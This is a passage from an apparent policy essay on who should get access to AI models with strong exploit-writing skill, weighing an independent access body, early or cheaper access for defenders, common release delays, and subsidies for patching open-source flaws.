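An independent body could decide who qualifies for access, instead of companies that profit from approving applicants. If the body that Anthropic suggested in April for projects like Glasswing also ran access, it could approve an applicant for defensive or offensive work, and every developer would apply that decision to its own models. Customers would then have no reason to look for the developer with the laxest checks. The body's funding would have to be independent of how many applicants it approved, or it too would profit from approving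 them.

The body would also have weaknesses. Developers would still see the requests and control the filters, so they would have to keep monitoring accounts and be able to suspend them quickly. If the body refused an honest researcher, the researcher could not try another developer. Foreign defenders might also distrust a body under US control because the order on Fable 5 cut them off overnight.

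Developers have shown some willingness to cooperate. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, signed the open letter published in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Signing is a much smaller commitment than letting an outside body decide who may buy a product, so it is weak evidence that the signatories would accept such a body.

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, at a lower price or with fewer blocks than everyone else. All three developers already do this to some extent. In its April action plan, OpenAI proposed reaching small hospitals, school districts and water companies through security providers and government-supported programmes, since many could not run such models themselves. In the two-developer model, this would increase the protection that loose access provides, with a smaller increase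 in harm, as long as those providers and programmes were secure.

Time is the hardest thing for a developer to give defenders voluntarily. Google gave its first group of defenders only 12 days with Gemini 4 Carbon before selling the ordinary version to everyone. A developer that waited two months would lose two months of sales, and its customers might move to a rival that did not wait. A common rule could require the same delay for every model above a certain level of exploit-writing skill, so that waiting put no developer at a disadvantage. The delay could not be very long, because open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber skill, according to estimates from July and October.

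Subsidies are easier to arrange, but most pay for access to models. By November, open-source maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so finding more flaws faster would do little to protect their users. Paying engineers to write, test and install patches would probably protect them more and give attackers no new capability.
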